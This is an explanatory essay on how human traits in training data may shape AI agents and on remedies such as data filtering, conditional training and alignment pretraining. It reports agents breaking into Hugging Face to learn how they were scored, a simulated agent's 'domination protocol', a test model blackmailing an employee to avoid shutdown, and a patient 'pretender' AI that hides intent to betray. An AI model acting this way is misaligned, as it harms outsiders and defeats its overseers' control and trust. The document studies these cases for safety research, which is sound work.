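The logs of whole communities showed the most aggression when food was plentiful. The average community in that condition had 0.33 labels for aggression, 0.37 for dominance, 0.23 for territorial conflict and 0.13 for punishment. These agents also had longer memories, but agents with the same memory and scarce food were less aggressive, so memory alone can't explain the result. The paper suggests that agents with enough to eat had resources to spare for defending territory. The result counts against the expectation that models fight mainly over scarce resources, though each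 condition had only five runs.

These figures do not measure attacks by coalitions. The software that identified communities counted both thefts and gifts as social ties, so two agents who kept robbing each other could belong to the same community. Coordinated attacks, in which several agents target the same victim at nearly the same time, had a separate label. But the rates the paper discusses are for aggression in general, and the alliances it describes formed to explore and share resources.

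The clearest sign of coalitional thinking came late in one simulation, when an agent wrote a "domination protocol" to unite everyone under a central leadership, with the instruction "Eliminate or neutralize any rival groups or threats". More notes followed, first with orders for agents to report to a command hub and then with calls for freedom and voluntary cooperation. This sequence resembles the plot of many novels about revolutions, which a model could have learned from human text. To show a tendency and not just a capacity, researchers would need to find that agents without assigned traits regularly followed such plans and attacked together.

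### The break-in at Hugging Face

The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face is a harder case because nobody had asked the OpenAI agents to play soldiers or rivals. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 700 of roughly 1,200 agents in contact with one another joined the attack. Some agents risked failing their own tasks to get information for the "collective".

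The agents cooperated, divided up work and harmed an outside organisation, Hugging Face. But it was not a rival group, and they seem to have targeted it mainly to learn how the evaluation scored them. That makes them more like the fishing crews than the football supporters, except that they broke into somebody else's property.

The agents' willingness to take risks for one another looks more like parochial altruism. But METR notes that some of the agents who took such risks believed they had already spoiled their own chances, so they may have had little to lose. Agents running on the same model and facing the same problem might also help one another only because they have the same goal. In Choi and Bowles's model, by contrast, fighters give up something they could have kept.

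Researchers could separate these explanations in a closed simulation with harmless tasks. Two teams of agents would work on similar problems, and any agent could join its teammates in deleting another team's work. Deleting it would cost the agent some of its own points and bring its team nothing. If J is the share of agents that join in, then:

coalitional effect = J(target is a rival team) − J(target belongs to no team)

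Agents that attack only as a means to an end should rarely join an attack in either case. A clearly positive effect would suggest that the rivalry itself makes agents more willing to do harm. The researchers could then vary other parts of the situation.

| Change | If agents only share a goal | If agents have a coalitional psychology |
|---|---|---|
| The information they want becomes freely available | The attack stops | Some agents continue it |
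| Another team wants the same information | The teams cooperate when it helps both | Agents exclude or attack the other team |
| A teammate takes the benefits without helping, in the final round | Agents ignore it | Agents pay to punish the teammate |
| A rival team appears, but the scoring stays the same | Effort stays the same | Agents work harder for their own team |

The final round matters because punishing a free rider in an earlier round could be a sensible way to get more help later. The last row is adapted from *The effect of intergroup competition outcome on ingroup cooperation* (Belinchón, Polo and colleagues, 2024). The paper predicted that repeated contests would make people cooperate more with their own group, whether it had won or lost the previous contest, because the group's status was at risk.

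Conformity could produce some of the same results, and some agents in the break-in may have joined because so many others had. Researchers could test this with a scripted history like Chen's, in which an agent's teammates refuse to attack. An agent that was only conforming should also refuse, while one that was more hostile to the rival team might try to recruit the others.

Reinforcement learning in competing teams could also teach agents to attack rivals and punish free riders, because teams that did so would win more often. Researchers would have to compare models trained with and without accounts of feuds, gangs and wars to find out whether the behaviour came from human text.

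## Filtering traits out of training data, and what is lost

To train a model without accounts of feuds, gangs and wars, a developer would first have to find those accounts among billions of documents. Developers already search for some kinds of text. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes how one team removed duplicates, personal data and sexual content from a language model's training data. The team plans to add detectors for individual harms, but its current list includes no character traits.

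*Toxicity of the Commons* (2024) reports that developers usually filter toxic text (rude, hateful or threatening language) by blocking web addresses, removing documents that contain a listed word, or using a trained classifier. Word lists can remove a particular fact or historical event, but *Position* (2026) notes that removing an abstract concept or a viewpoint takes a model-based filter. In-group bias, status seeking and coalitional aggression are abstract concepts, so a developer would need a classifier to filter them out.

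### Building the filter

The developer starts by describing the trait in terms a labeller can check. "Tribal" is too vague. A text might instead count as showing in-group bias if the writer judges the same act differently depending on which group did it, or gives someone's group as the reason for treating them better or worse. Labellers also need to know how to handle fictional characters who talk like this and journalists who quote people who do.

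The developer then trains a classifier on a labelled sample and uses it to score the rest. The classifier has to use little compute per document because it will process the entire dataset. The developer also has to choose the threshold score for removal. A lower threshold removes more of the text that shows the trait, but also more text that doesn't.

The developer can delete the flagged passages, mask them or replace them. Masking lets the model read a passage, but the training program ignores the model's predictions of the words in it. Replacement substitutes a blank marker or a rewritten version. In the thread about the foul, masking the insult would let the model read that a Harbour supporter called Vale fans cheats, and would train it to predict the moderator's reply but not the insult.

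An invented dataset shows how much innocent text a filter can remove. Suppose that 20 of 1,000 documents express in-group bias, and that a classifier catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 5% of the rest. It removes 18 biased documents and 49 innocent ones, or 67 in total, and leaves 2 biased documents behind. So 73% of the text the developer throws away is innocent. In general, if p is the share of documents that express the trait, r is the share of those that the classifier catches and f is the share of innocent documents that it flags, then:

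innocent share of removals = f(1 − p) / [rp + f(1 − p)]

| Biased documents per 1,000 | Biased documents caught | Innocent documents flagged | Total removed | Innocent share of removals | Biased documents left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 90% | 5% | 67 | 73% | 2 |
| 20 | 60% | 1% | 22 | 45% | 8 |
| 200 | 90% | 5% | 220 | 18% | 20 |

A higher threshold, as in the middle row, might spare most of the unbiased documents but leave four times as many biased ones. In the last row, the trait is ten times as common, so most of the deletions are justified, but the developer loses more than a fifth of the dataset.

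Even if only two documents in a thousand are biased, a dataset of a billion documents contains two million biased ones. Models can learn from small fragments of text. Rathi and Radford (2026) note in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* that GPT-2 learned some basic French from short French phrases inside English documents.

### Why a trait is harder to find than a topic

Favouritism is harder to recognise in training data than medical writing, which has its own vocabulary and much of which appears in journals and textbooks. In a novel, favouritism might appear as a line such as "He was one of ours, so nobody asked where the money went." Historians describe it in accounts of dynasties, and neighbours express it when they gossip about the new family. Because these passages share no distinctive vocabulary, a labeller would have to understand each situation to recognise the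 favouritism in it.

Sometimes the bias is in the selection of documents rather than in any one of them. A Harbour fan site could accurately report every foul by a Vale player and never mention a foul by Harbour. No single report would be biased, so a classifier that scored them one at a time would keep them all. A model trained on them would still learn that only Vale players foul.

Text that condemns tribalism is also easy to confuse with text that expresses it, because a critic usually repeats the words under criticism. Philosophers call this *mentioning* words, as opposed to *using* them. Gligorić, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech*, studied hateful or false statements paired with replies that refute them. In one pair, the first writer makes an antisemitic claim about greed, and the second repeats it to trace it to medieval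 stereotypes. The longest run of words that a reply shared with the original statement averaged 3.4 words.

GPT-4 misclassified mention as use in 20% of the replies to hate speech. When the researchers asked it whether the replies were themselves hate speech, it wrongly flagged 9% of them. Perspective, a widely used program that scores comments for toxicity, wrongly flagged 20%. When the prompt explained the distinction between use and mention, the language models made fewer errors.

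These models are old, and a leading model today would probably make fewer mistakes. But a developer can't afford to run a leading model over trillions of words, and Rathi and Radford's final classifier had only 224 million parameters. A small classifier that confuses use with mention would be especially harmful in a filter for in-group bias, because many of the 49 innocent documents could be essays against prejudice, which a developer would want the model to learn from.

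### Removing partisan sentences

The second study by Hu and colleagues comes closest to a direct test of filtering out in-group bias. They couldn't afford to pretrain models on text without the bias, so they changed the fine-tuning text instead. They first fine-tuned models from three families, including GPT-2, on Twitter posts by US Republicans and Democrats. Before fine-tuning, the odds of a positive sentence were 86% higher after "We are" than after "They are", and the odds of a negative sentence were 83% higher after "They are" than after "We are". After fine-tuning, these figures rose to 361% and 550%.

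They then fine-tuned the smallest GPT-2 on edited versions of the posts. They picked out sentences containing words such as "we" or "they" and used a dictionary-based program to label each one positive, negative or neutral. Some versions of the dataset left out half or all of the positive sentences about "we", others left out half or all of the negative sentences about "they", and others left out both kinds.

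Removing half of either kind reduced the bias only slightly, and removing all of one kind reduced it further. Removing all of both kinds lowered the bias to about the level of the original GPT-2 or below it, and the gap in positive sentences almost disappeared. Text can therefore cause this bias, and filtering can prevent most of the increase. But because removing half had little effect, a classifier that misses many biased passages might achieve little.

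The test was also unusually favourable to filtering, because the researchers had removed from the posts almost exactly the sentences that their measure of bias counts, and a model trained on fewer such sentences will write fewer of them. The results were similar with other openings, such as "Our way is". But the researchers did not ask the models to share out money or judge a foul, so a model that stopped praising "us" could still favour its own side in decisions like these.

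Their labels were also crude. The filter would probably remove "They are terrified and in pain" because it is a negative sentence about "them", even though the writer is sympathetic. In an earlier version of the paper, Hu and colleagues reported that removing both kinds of sentence also eliminated the original model's general tendency to write positive sentences, which is a small collateral loss.

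### Filtering one word at a time

Rathi and Radford ran a much larger experiment, but they filtered out a topic rather than a trait. They tried to stop models from learning medicine, a safe stand-in for dangerous knowledge, while leaving their knowledge of biology intact. They pretrained models of up to 1.8 billion parameters and compared deleting whole documents with filtering individual tokens.

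The researchers labeled tokens using a *sparse autoencoder*, which breaks a model's activations down into thousands of features that people can describe. They kept 600 features related to medicine. A token counted as medical if it strongly activated at least two of them, or if it was next to a medical token and activated one. They trained a small classifier on these labels and used it to label the rest of the data. Then they either masked the medical tokens or replaced each one with a blank marker.

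For the same loss of medical ability, filtering tokens reduced ability in biology less than filtering documents did. Token filtering also worked better as models grew. With token replacement, the largest model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about one seven-thousandth of the computing power, compared with about one thirtieth for document filtering. On two medical exams, the filtered models scored close to chance. Biology scores fell slightly, and scores in more distant subjects did not fall noticeably.

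One advantage token filtering could have for character traits is that a developer could mask part of a document, such as a single partisan sentence in a match report, and keep the rest. Rathi and Radford suggest that developers could use filtering to shift a model's character. They "hypothesize that our results likely extend" to such uses, but did not test this.

They found that replacing medical tokens made it easier to train a model to refuse medical questions. They attribute this to the model only having to separate words it had trained on from words it had not. They add that this would not work for toxicity, because a model will have trained on the same words in harmless contexts. That gives reason to doubt it would work for in-group bias either, since words like "ours", "theirs" and "cheats" appear everywhere, and a filter could not make them unfamiliar without ruining the model's English.

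Labelling errors would probably also be more common for traits. People can usually agree on whether "insert the catheter" is medical, but they would agree less often on whether a proud speech at a village fair is biased. Rathi and Radford deliberately flipped some of their classifier's labels and found that even a small increase in errors made filtering much less effective. Lowering the threshold for filtering could compensate in larger models, but it also harmed their performance on other text.

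A filtered model can also learn from its prompt what the filter removed from its training data. Rathi and Radford cite work by O'Brien and colleagues showing that document filtering is not robust when the model can retrieve the missing information while it runs. Chen's experiments with scripted histories suggest that a filter for in-group bias could have the same weakness.

### Choosing data by its predicted effect

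A developer could look for examples that are likely to make a model behave badly, instead of describing a trait and searching for it. In *Alignment Forecasting*, Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026) built a system that reads a fine-tuning dataset and predicts which of 16 kinds of misconduct training on it will increase. The list includes deception, flattery and seeking power, but not in-group bias or coalitional aggression. A classifier then reads each example together with the forecast and removes those that show the predicted behaviour.

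The researchers tried this on 1,000 examples from UltraChat, a public collection of conversations written for training chatbots, and the system removed 244. To check the system's choices, they also trained models on datasets with 244 random examples removed. They then gave the models multiple-choice questions, each with one answer that showed bad behavior, and measured how much more often the models chose that answer after fine-tuning.

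| Model | Added misconduct, no filtering (points) | Forecast-based filtering (points) | Random deletion (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 2.05 | 0.92 | 4.08 |
| Nemotron-3 Super 120B | 1.30 | 1.04 | 1.71 |
| GPT-4.1 | 1.28 | 1.17 | 0.73 |

Filtering helped Qwen3.5-4B considerably, but random deletion worked better for GPT-4.1. In judge-scored long conversations between another AI model and versions of GPT-4.1, filtering had no clear advantage over leaving the data alone. Chen and colleagues point out that UltraChat contained little misconduct to remove. After they replaced a tenth of the data with flattering business advice, filtering reduced the added misconduct by 26% in one model and 59% in another.

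A related experiment shows how a filter can miss conduct that looks ordinary in any single example. The researchers mixed harmless answers with two kinds of bad ones, flattering business advice and deliberately poor programming help. The classifier caught only 2% of the poor programming help without the forecasts and 21% with them. A shallow answer about code looks like an honest attempt by somebody who doesn't know much, and the pattern is visible only across many answers. The one-sided fan site would present the same difficulty.

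Comparing filtering with random deletion is a useful precaution in any study of filtering. If a model becomes less biased after losing 7% of its training text, it might have improved because it had less text or by chance. Filtering may also add little to other methods. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice and colleagues, 2026) found that filtering text about AI added little once the training data included enough positive examples.

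### What earlier filters removed by mistake

Developers have more experience filtering toxic text, and learned early that it has side effects. In 2021 Jesse Dodge and colleagues examined C4, a large collection of web text whose makers had deleted every page containing a word on a list of obscenities. *Data Caricatures* (2025) cites their work as evidence that the list disproportionately removed text in African American Language, a variety of English. *What Are They Filtering Out?* (2025) adds that the filtering was associated with fewer terms for groups vulnerable to discrimination. *Data Management For Training Large Language Models* (2023) summarises two other studies from 2021, which found that removing toxic text also marginalised dialects and mentions of minorities.

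Later filters have not solved the problem. Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026), in *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, tested four well-known filters on sentences from the web. Among sentences that at least one filter flagged, a list of sexual terms flagged 77% of those mentioning transgender people and 49% of those mentioning people who are not transgender. Automated systems also flagged a sentence about prejudice that human annotators would have kept, in which a critic described how badly audiences in the early 1970s received a Black woman who sang frankly about sex.

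Overall, the annotators would have kept 88.5% of the text that the filters flagged. This figure probably overstates the error rate, because Stranisci and colleagues had only two annotators and chose many sentences on which the automated systems disagreed. The pattern still matters for in-group bias, because a filter for that trait has to screen text that names groups, and members of minorities often write about their own group with pride or about another group with anger. If the filter removed much of this writing, the model would learn less about those minorities and might treat them worse, which could increase the bias that the developer wanted to remove.

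In *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023) pretrained 28 models of 1.5 billion parameters on differently filtered data to measure how filtering affected the models' abilities. Removing toxic documents made the models produce less toxic text, but also made them worse at recognising toxicity and at answering questions on a range of subjects. Books scored as the most toxic kind of source, but were also well written and among the most useful for training. People write most fully about rivalry and loyalty in novels and memoirs, so a filter for these traits would probably remove many books too.

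More recent work suggests that models can benefit even from text that looks worthless. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto, 2026) compared training on unfiltered web text with training on the output of five standard filters, which kept between 2% and 50% of it. Small models did better with filtered text. Large models with enough training did best with unfiltered text, and some even improved when the researchers added documents with the words in random order. The study tested filters for language and quality, and it measured how well models predicted text, not how they behaved. For a trait filter, it suggests only that innocent text has some value even when it looks dispensable, so a developer should count the 49 wrongly flagged documents as a loss.

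### Learning from bad text

If toxic text teaches a model to recognise toxicity, it might also help developers to suppress it. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, tested this idea. They started from the fact that a model represents many concepts, or features, as directions in the space of its activations. A model has more features than dimensions, so the directions have to overlap. The researchers define the *entanglement* of a feature i as its largest overlap with any other feature:

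Eᵢ = max |vᵢ · vⱼ|, over all j ≠ i

where each v is a direction of length 1. The value is 0 if the feature's direction is perpendicular to all the others and 1 if it coincides with another or points exactly the opposite way. Entanglement matters for steering. If a developer moves the activations by an amount α along vᵢ, the model's reading of feature j changes by α(vᵢ · vⱼ). When the overlap is 0.8, a shift of 10 units away from toxicity also moves the other feature by 8 units, and if that feature is something like medical advice, the model gets worse at it. When the overlap is 0.1, the other feature moves by only 1 unit.

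In a tiny network with 12 features and four dimensions, Li and colleagues made some features rare in the training data. The rare features were more entangled than the others, but their entanglement fell sharply towards the average as the researchers added more examples of them. A model trained on almost no toxic text may similarly lack a distinct direction for toxicity, which would make toxicity hard to suppress without affecting something else.

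The researchers then trained versions of Olmo-1B, an open model with about a billion parameters. They kept the amount of clean text from C4 constant and varied the number of posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abuse, so that these made up 0%, 5%, 10%, 15%, 20% or 25% of the data. They trained each version twice.

The models became steadily better at detecting toxicity as the share of 4chan posts grew, and moderate amounts also improved their general knowledge. Li and colleagues trained simple classifiers, called *probes*, to tell toxic text from harmless text using the activations in each part of the model. When 4chan posts made up 25% of the training data, the probes' average accuracy was just under one percentage point higher, but more parts of the model yielded especially accurate probes, and steering acts on those parts.

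Without steering, the models trained on 4chan posts wrote more toxic text than the clean model, but with steering they wrote less. The toxicity scores below run from 0 to 100, and a higher prediction loss means the model has become worse at predicting ordinary text.

| Training data | Steering | Toxicity on ToxiGen prompts | Toxicity on Real Toxicity Prompts | Prediction loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
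| Clean | None | 41.40 | 31.15 | 2.60 |
| | Weak | 36.30 | 24.83 | 2.63 |
| | Medium | 28.31 | 20.41 | 2.72 |
| | Strong | 19.82 | 13.33 | 2.88 |
| 10% from 4chan | None | 49.50 | 46.08 | 2.62 |
| | Weak | 16.25 | 20.09 | 2.65 |
| | Medium | 8.19 | 14.28 | 2.85 |
| | Strong | 2.63 | 7.11 | 3.23 |

With weak steering, the model whose training data was 10% 4chan posts was less toxic on the ToxiGen prompts than the clean model with strong steering, and it lost much less of its general ability. The advantage was smaller on the other set of prompts, where the 4chan model with medium steering was about as toxic as the clean model with strong steering and lost about as much ability. Strong steering damaged the 4chan model more than the clean model. The benefit of adding toxic text began to shrink once it made up more than 10% of the training data.

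The 4chan data also made preference tuning more effective. After it, toxicity on the ToxiGen prompts was 38.9 for the clean model and 27.5 for the model trained with 10% 4chan posts. After ordinary fine-tuning, the difference was much smaller, 39.3 against 37.6. The evidence is good for small models and this kind of text, but 10% may not be the right amount for a model hundreds of times larger.

Toxicity is only a proxy for an evolved disposition. Perspective, which scored the models' output, rates how a comment is likely to come across to readers, but people can express bias, ambition or group hostility politely. Perspective would give a low score to a committee's courteous rejections of every applicant from the next village, and a high score to two old friends swearing at each other over cards.

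In-group bias also differs from toxicity in how common it is. Li and colleagues could start with almost no toxic text and add some, whereas ordinary web text contains plenty of favouritism. Models may therefore already have a distinct direction for it, just as Mistral Small had a hostility pattern that researchers could steer. If so, adding more quarrels to the training data might not help, and removing some might do little harm. Li and colleagues suggest testing whether their result extends to other features that matter for alignment, and in-group bias would be a good candidate.

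### What a model might stop understanding

A developer who removes text about rivalry, ambition and group violence also removes much of what people have written about why they behave as they do. A user who asks why her sister-in-law keeps mentioning the price of the new kitchen needs an assistant that recognises status seeking. A mediator preparing for talks between two villages needs the assistant to predict what will offend each side.

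There is some evidence that making models nicer can make them worse at predicting people's decisions. Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026), in *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive*, compared 120 base models with the assistants developers had made from them. The models predicted 10,050 decisions that people made while bargaining, negotiating or playing other games over several rounds. In the comparisons that gave usable results, the base model predicted better 213 times and the assistant 22 times. Telling the models to take a selfish or emotional role did not close the gap.

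The assistants did better at predicting decisions in single-round games, and even in the first round of longer games. Shapira and colleagues think that post-training makes models predict behaviour that people approve of, which is a reasonable guess until someone has a grievance and people start to retaliate and hold grudges. Post-training caused this loss, so it is only an analogy for the effect of filtering. A filter might do more damage, because a base model trained on little text about revenge would have less information to predict it from, or it might do less, because it would not distort the model's other predictions.

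Filtering could also weaken a model's ability to recognise manipulation. A swindler may flatter a lonely man, tell him that his family has never appreciated him and ask him to keep their friendship secret. An assistant that recognises this pattern can warn him. The toxicity studies suggest that models recognise bad conduct better when their training data contains more of it. Rathi and Radford found that their filtered models could tell medical text from other text but struggled to tell neurology from infectious disease. A model trained on few examples of manipulation might similarly detect that a conversation is unusual but fail to distinguish a swindler from a shy admirer.

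Masking could reduce these losses, because the model would still read the swindler's messages and learn to predict what happened to the victim. A model can still learn something about masked words from their context, which Rathi and Radford regard as a possible drawback when filtering medical text but which might be an advantage when filtering manipulation. Masking can't preserve everything, though, because for a language model, predicting that an angry man will say something cruel is nearly the same skill as writing the cruel remark.

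Loyalty and cooperation may be the hardest traits to protect. In experiments, people favour their own group mainly by giving its members extra help, and in Choi and Bowles's simulations altruism and hostility to outsiders spread only together. The two may still be separable in a language model, which has no evolutionary history and could learn kindness from text that has nothing to do with groups. No experiment has tested whether filtering out one weakens the other.

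The same text can show both in-group bias and generosity. Suppose a miners' club collects money for a member's widow, and a local paper reports that the miners "look after their own". A labeller could reasonably mark the report as in-group bias, because the club would not have helped a stranger's widow, but deleting it would also remove an example of generosity. A developer could instead rewrite the report so that the club helps both widows, but thousands of such changes would give the model a false picture of how people behave. To test the effect of deletion, researchers could train one model with such reports and another without them, then compare how readily each helps a stranger, keeps a promise to a colleague and favours its own group.

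## Keeping human text and teaching the model a separate AI role

A developer who fears that filtering would leave a model ignorant of people could keep the human text and add examples of how an AI should behave, as Dearnaley proposes in *A Bitter Lesson Approach to Aligning AGI and ASI*.

### The problem with selfless people

Dearnaley starts with a simpler plan, in which every character in a synthetic training set has the same goal, such as making paperclips. A model trained only on this text could imitate only characters with that goal, and anyone trying to jailbreak it would first have to explain that other goals are possible.

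The same plan fails if the goal is the well-being of all humanity. Every person in the training set would have to be selfless, and therefore unrealistic. Real users put themselves and their families first, so the model might treat them as impostors or try to change their nature.

Dearnaley therefore wants the training data to include deceit, prejudice and greed. In one of his examples, a starving man called Joe takes a carving knife to a park and stops a wealthy-looking stranger. The model should be able to predict what Joe says next, but it should not act on motives like Joe's when it works for somebody.

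His solution is to fill the training data with text in which humans behave as they really do, while AIs always act for the good of humanity as a whole. Tags mark where an AI's words, thoughts and actions begin and end. Whenever a human acts selfishly at other people's expense, an AI narrator points this out. The software that runs the finished model starts it in the AI role and stops it if it produces the tag that ends that role.

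### Conditional training

The mechanism comes from *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, in which Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023) used *conditional training* throughout pretraining. This method puts a label before each piece of text, and the model learns which text tends to follow which label. Other researchers had already used such labels to control what models write.

Korbak and colleagues had a classifier score every sentence of the training data. If R is the score and t a threshold, then:

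label = "good" if R(sentence) ≥ t, and "bad" otherwise

The model trained on all the sentences, including the bad ones. To generate text, the researchers prompted the model with the "good" label. According to *Aligning language models with human preferences* (2024), in the toxicity experiments they also set the probability of both labels to zero after that, so the model could not switch to "bad".

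Conditional training cut the average toxicity score of the model's text to 0.0011, from 0.0141 with ordinary pretraining. Deleting the worst documents also reduced toxicity, but conditional training gave a better balance between low toxicity and general ability. It also worked better than adding the labels only in fine-tuning, after ordinary pretraining. These results are now mainly of historical interest, because the models had only 124 million parameters. The same classifier labelled the training data and scored the output, so the models may partly have learned to avoid what that classifier scores as toxic rather than toxicity itself.

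Dearnaley uses tags to mark who is speaking, whereas Korbak and colleagues marked whether a sentence was bad. This makes labelling much easier, since a developer can tell which passages an AI character speaks without a classifier for in-group bias. But his narrator has to comment on every selfish act, and finding those acts is as hard as it would be for filtering.

### One tagged passage

The quarrel between Harbour and Vale supporters might look like this in Dearnaley's training set. He has a separate role for humans quoted by an AI, so the AI can report what somebody said without leaving its own role.

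| Role | Text | What the model could learn |
|---|---|---|
| Human | "Typical Vale. Their fans are all cheats." | Supporters blame a whole group for one player's foul |
| AI | "One Vale player fouled a striker. This supporter excused the same tackle by a Harbour player last week." | An AI holds both sides to the same standard |
| Human quoted by an AI | "Let's all go and wait for their coaches at..." | People recruit one another for attacks |
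| AI | "He then named a place, which I have left out because it could help somebody arrange an attack." | An AI can describe aggression without assisting it |

The tags let the model make two different predictions from the same words. Suppose that after "Vale fans are all", human passages continue with "cheats" 40% of the time and AI passages never do. If half the passages come from each class and nothing shows who is speaking, the best prediction is:

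P("cheats") = 0.5 × 40% + 0.5 × 0% = 20%

With tags, the model can give partisan abuse a probability of 40% in the human role and almost zero in the AI role. The model can still produce such abuse, but starting it in the AI role should make that unlikely.

Writing enough of this text could be expensive. In 2024 Dearnaley estimated that a model with human-level abilities would need a quadrillion tokens, or about ten billion books, and that other models could write and check them for roughly $40 billion. He later suggested that AI passages might need to make up only 10%, 1% or even 0.1% of the data.

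### Changing only the text about AI

The best controlled test of adding an AI role is *Alignment Pretraining*, published in January 2026. Tice and colleagues compared four 6.9-billion-parameter models that differed in what their training data contained about AI. Each was trained on about 550 billion tokens.

The first model trained on ordinary web text. For the second, the researchers used a list of terms to filter out most documents about AI, about 9% of the pretraining data, and repeated other documents to replace them. The other two trained on the ordinary text plus synthetic documents, about 1% of the total, in which AIs made either bad or good choices in high-stakes situations. Documents about good choices often described the tempting alternative and why the AI rejected it.

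The researchers then told each model that it was an AI and gave it 4,174 two-option questions. In one, the model is designing its successor and can either give it the developers' goals or secretly make it loyal to the model's own. Of the questions, 2,671 came from articles and podcasts, and the synthetic documents covered situations like the ones in them. The other 1,503 came from a textbook, and the researchers wrote no documents for them.

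| Training data | Bad choices, article questions | Bad choices, held-out questions | Article questions after post-training | Held-out questions after post-training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% | 35% | 29% |
| Text about AI filtered out | 31% | 22% | 31% | 25% |
| Bad AI conduct added | 51% | 40% | 27% | 19% |
| Good AI conduct added | 9% | 6% | 13% | 10% |
| Filtered, good conduct added | 4% | 4% | 16% | 13% |

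Adding good examples reduced bad choices much more than filtering did. The benefit extended to the held-out questions and persisted after post-training. When prompted to be helpful, honest and harmless, the ordinary model still chose badly on 34% of the article questions, compared with 9% for the model trained with good examples. The last row shows a further experiment that combined the two methods, with little added benefit.

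A model that guessed would choose badly half the time, so the 45% figure may mean that the ordinary model had little preference either way. The fall to 9% is therefore better evidence that good examples create a good tendency than that web text had created a bad one.

The model with added bad examples made fewer bad choices after post-training than the ordinary model. This resembles Li and colleagues' finding that toxic text can make toxicity easier to suppress, but the result depended on timing. When Tice and colleagues added the bad documents only late in training, the finished assistants chose badly 45% to 46% of the time.

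Adding 500 million tokens of good examples only in the final 1% of training gave a rate of 15% after post-training, almost as low as the 13% from using ten times as many tokens throughout. A developer could therefore try the method on an existing base model without repeating all of pretraining.

As a side effect, the average score across seven tests of knowledge, reasoning and other abilities fell slightly, from 49% to between 45% and 47%. The researchers trained each version only once, so some of the difference could be chance.

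### What happened to the Dark Triad

An appendix to the study covers human traits more directly. The models took a test of the Dark Triad (narcissism, Machiavellianism and psychopathy), with questions such as whether it is acceptable to destroy a rival's business as revenge. Each question had two answers that showed the trait and two that did not.

Base models trained on documents about good AI conduct scored lower on Machiavellianism and psychopathy than the ordinary base model. Filtering out text about AI raised the scores. Tice and colleagues think the filtered model had learned little about how an AI should behave, so its answers moved closer to random guesses, which would show the trait half the time. Post-training removed most of the differences, and scores on ordinary personality traits, such as agreeableness, barely changed. The documents therefore seem to have taught the models how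 an AI handles particular dangers more than they changed the models' general character.

The study changed what the models read about AI rather than filtering out human traits. It did not test for in-group bias, a desire for status or coalitional aggression, and it did not use Dearnaley's tags or lock the models into a role. Its two-option questions measured what a model says an AI would do, which may differ from what the model does when it works as an agent. The good examples did not prevent emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on a narrow kind of bad conduct makes a model behave badly more widely. After fine-tuning on bad medical advice, for example, all four models gave harmful answers on unrelated subjects.

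### Stories about good AIs at Anthropic

Anthropic has used a related method on every model it has released since Claude Opus 4.5. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, describe training base models on synthetic documents about the principles Anthropic wants its Claude models to follow and synthetic stories about AIs that act well. This training comes after pretraining and before the model learns to chat.

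In one fictional test, an AI agent discovers that an employee is about to shut it down and that he is having an affair. Training on a large set of documents and stories reduced the share of trials in which the model blackmailed him from 65% to 19%. None of the stories was specifically about blackmail, so the model had applied what it learned to a new situation.

Tice and colleagues had tried public-domain novels rewritten to include a kind AI, such as a *Huckleberry Finn* with a cheerful and steadfast AI companion, and found them much less effective than documents about specific dangers. Anthropic's stories may have worked better because they explained the characters' reasons, or because the models were larger. Kutasov and colleagues are not sure which features of the stories matter.

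The benefit in their experiments lasted through reinforcement learning that rewarded harmless behaviour. They did not test whether it would last if the rewards encouraged cheating, and they do not expect the method to prevent such cheating.

### When later training disagrees

Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, found that a small amount of contrary training can override the documents. They invented a world in which an AI dispatcher chooses crews for trading ships. They trained some models on 190 million tokens about dispatchers who follow a charter of rules, and others on text about dispatchers who maximise profit. They then trained all the models on 8,192 examples in which the charter and profit favoured the same crew. In new cases where the two conflicted, the largest model, with about 110 billion parameters, followed the charter 90% of the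 time if it had been trained on the text about the charter.

The researchers then replaced 164 of the examples, or 2%, with cases in which the dispatcher chose profit over the charter. The same model now followed the charter only 13% of the time. It could still recite the charter and, in conversation, endorsed the rules about as often as before. A developer who only asked the model about its role would have missed the change.

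The documents were also a weak substitute for examples. In another experiment, the fine-tuning examples demonstrated only five of the charter's seven rules. The documents raised compliance with the other two from 19% to 53% in the largest model and from 26% to 37% in a smaller one. When the researchers removed demonstrations of those two rules from the documents and left only descriptions, the benefit shrank further.

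Reinforcement learning weakened the effect too. In a model that answered without reasoning first, the documents raised charter-following by 34 percentage points after ordinary fine-tuning but by only 8 after reinforcement learning. Among models that did reason first, some quoted the charter but still chose the more profitable crew.

These results are compatible with Anthropic's, because Anthropic's later training supported the documents rather than contradicting them. Baines and colleagues caution that their methods may differ from the leading companies' methods. But if the result carries over to in-group bias, a developer could teach a model an AI role that treats Leeds and Bristol staff alike, then lose most of the benefit because one fine-tuning conversation in fifty rewarded loyalty to the user's own office.

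### An AI that only appears good

A model could also learn the wrong lesson from stories about good AIs. An AI that behaves well in a story might be honest, or it might be dishonest and waiting for a better opportunity. If both would behave the same way in every story, the model can't learn from the stories which one to imitate, however many there are.

Simple probability shows when more stories would help. Suppose a pretender would betray people in a share d of the stories that give it a safe opportunity. If n such stories contain no betrayal, then:

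odds of a pretender afterwards = odds before × (1 − d)ⁿ

With d = 0.1 and 50 stories, the odds fall to about 0.5% of their original value. If the pretender would wait for circumstances that no story describes, d is zero and the odds never change.

Developers could therefore include stories set many years after an AI's release, in which it has had many chances to betray people unobserved and has taken none of them. Fiction may help here, because novelists rarely introduce a traitor who never betrays anybody. The stories would still be consistent with an AI that was only pretending to be loyal and was very patient, so developers would also have to look for evidence in the model's behaviour and internal activations.

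### Leaks between the roles

The human and AI roles share the same parameters, and a tag does not guarantee that their motives stay separate. Dearnaley counts it as a clear failure if the model starts acting on a human motive without first producing the tag that ends the AI role. He expects this to be very rare, because it would never happen in the training data, but wants developers to test for it. They could also train probes to detect which role the model's activations resemble.

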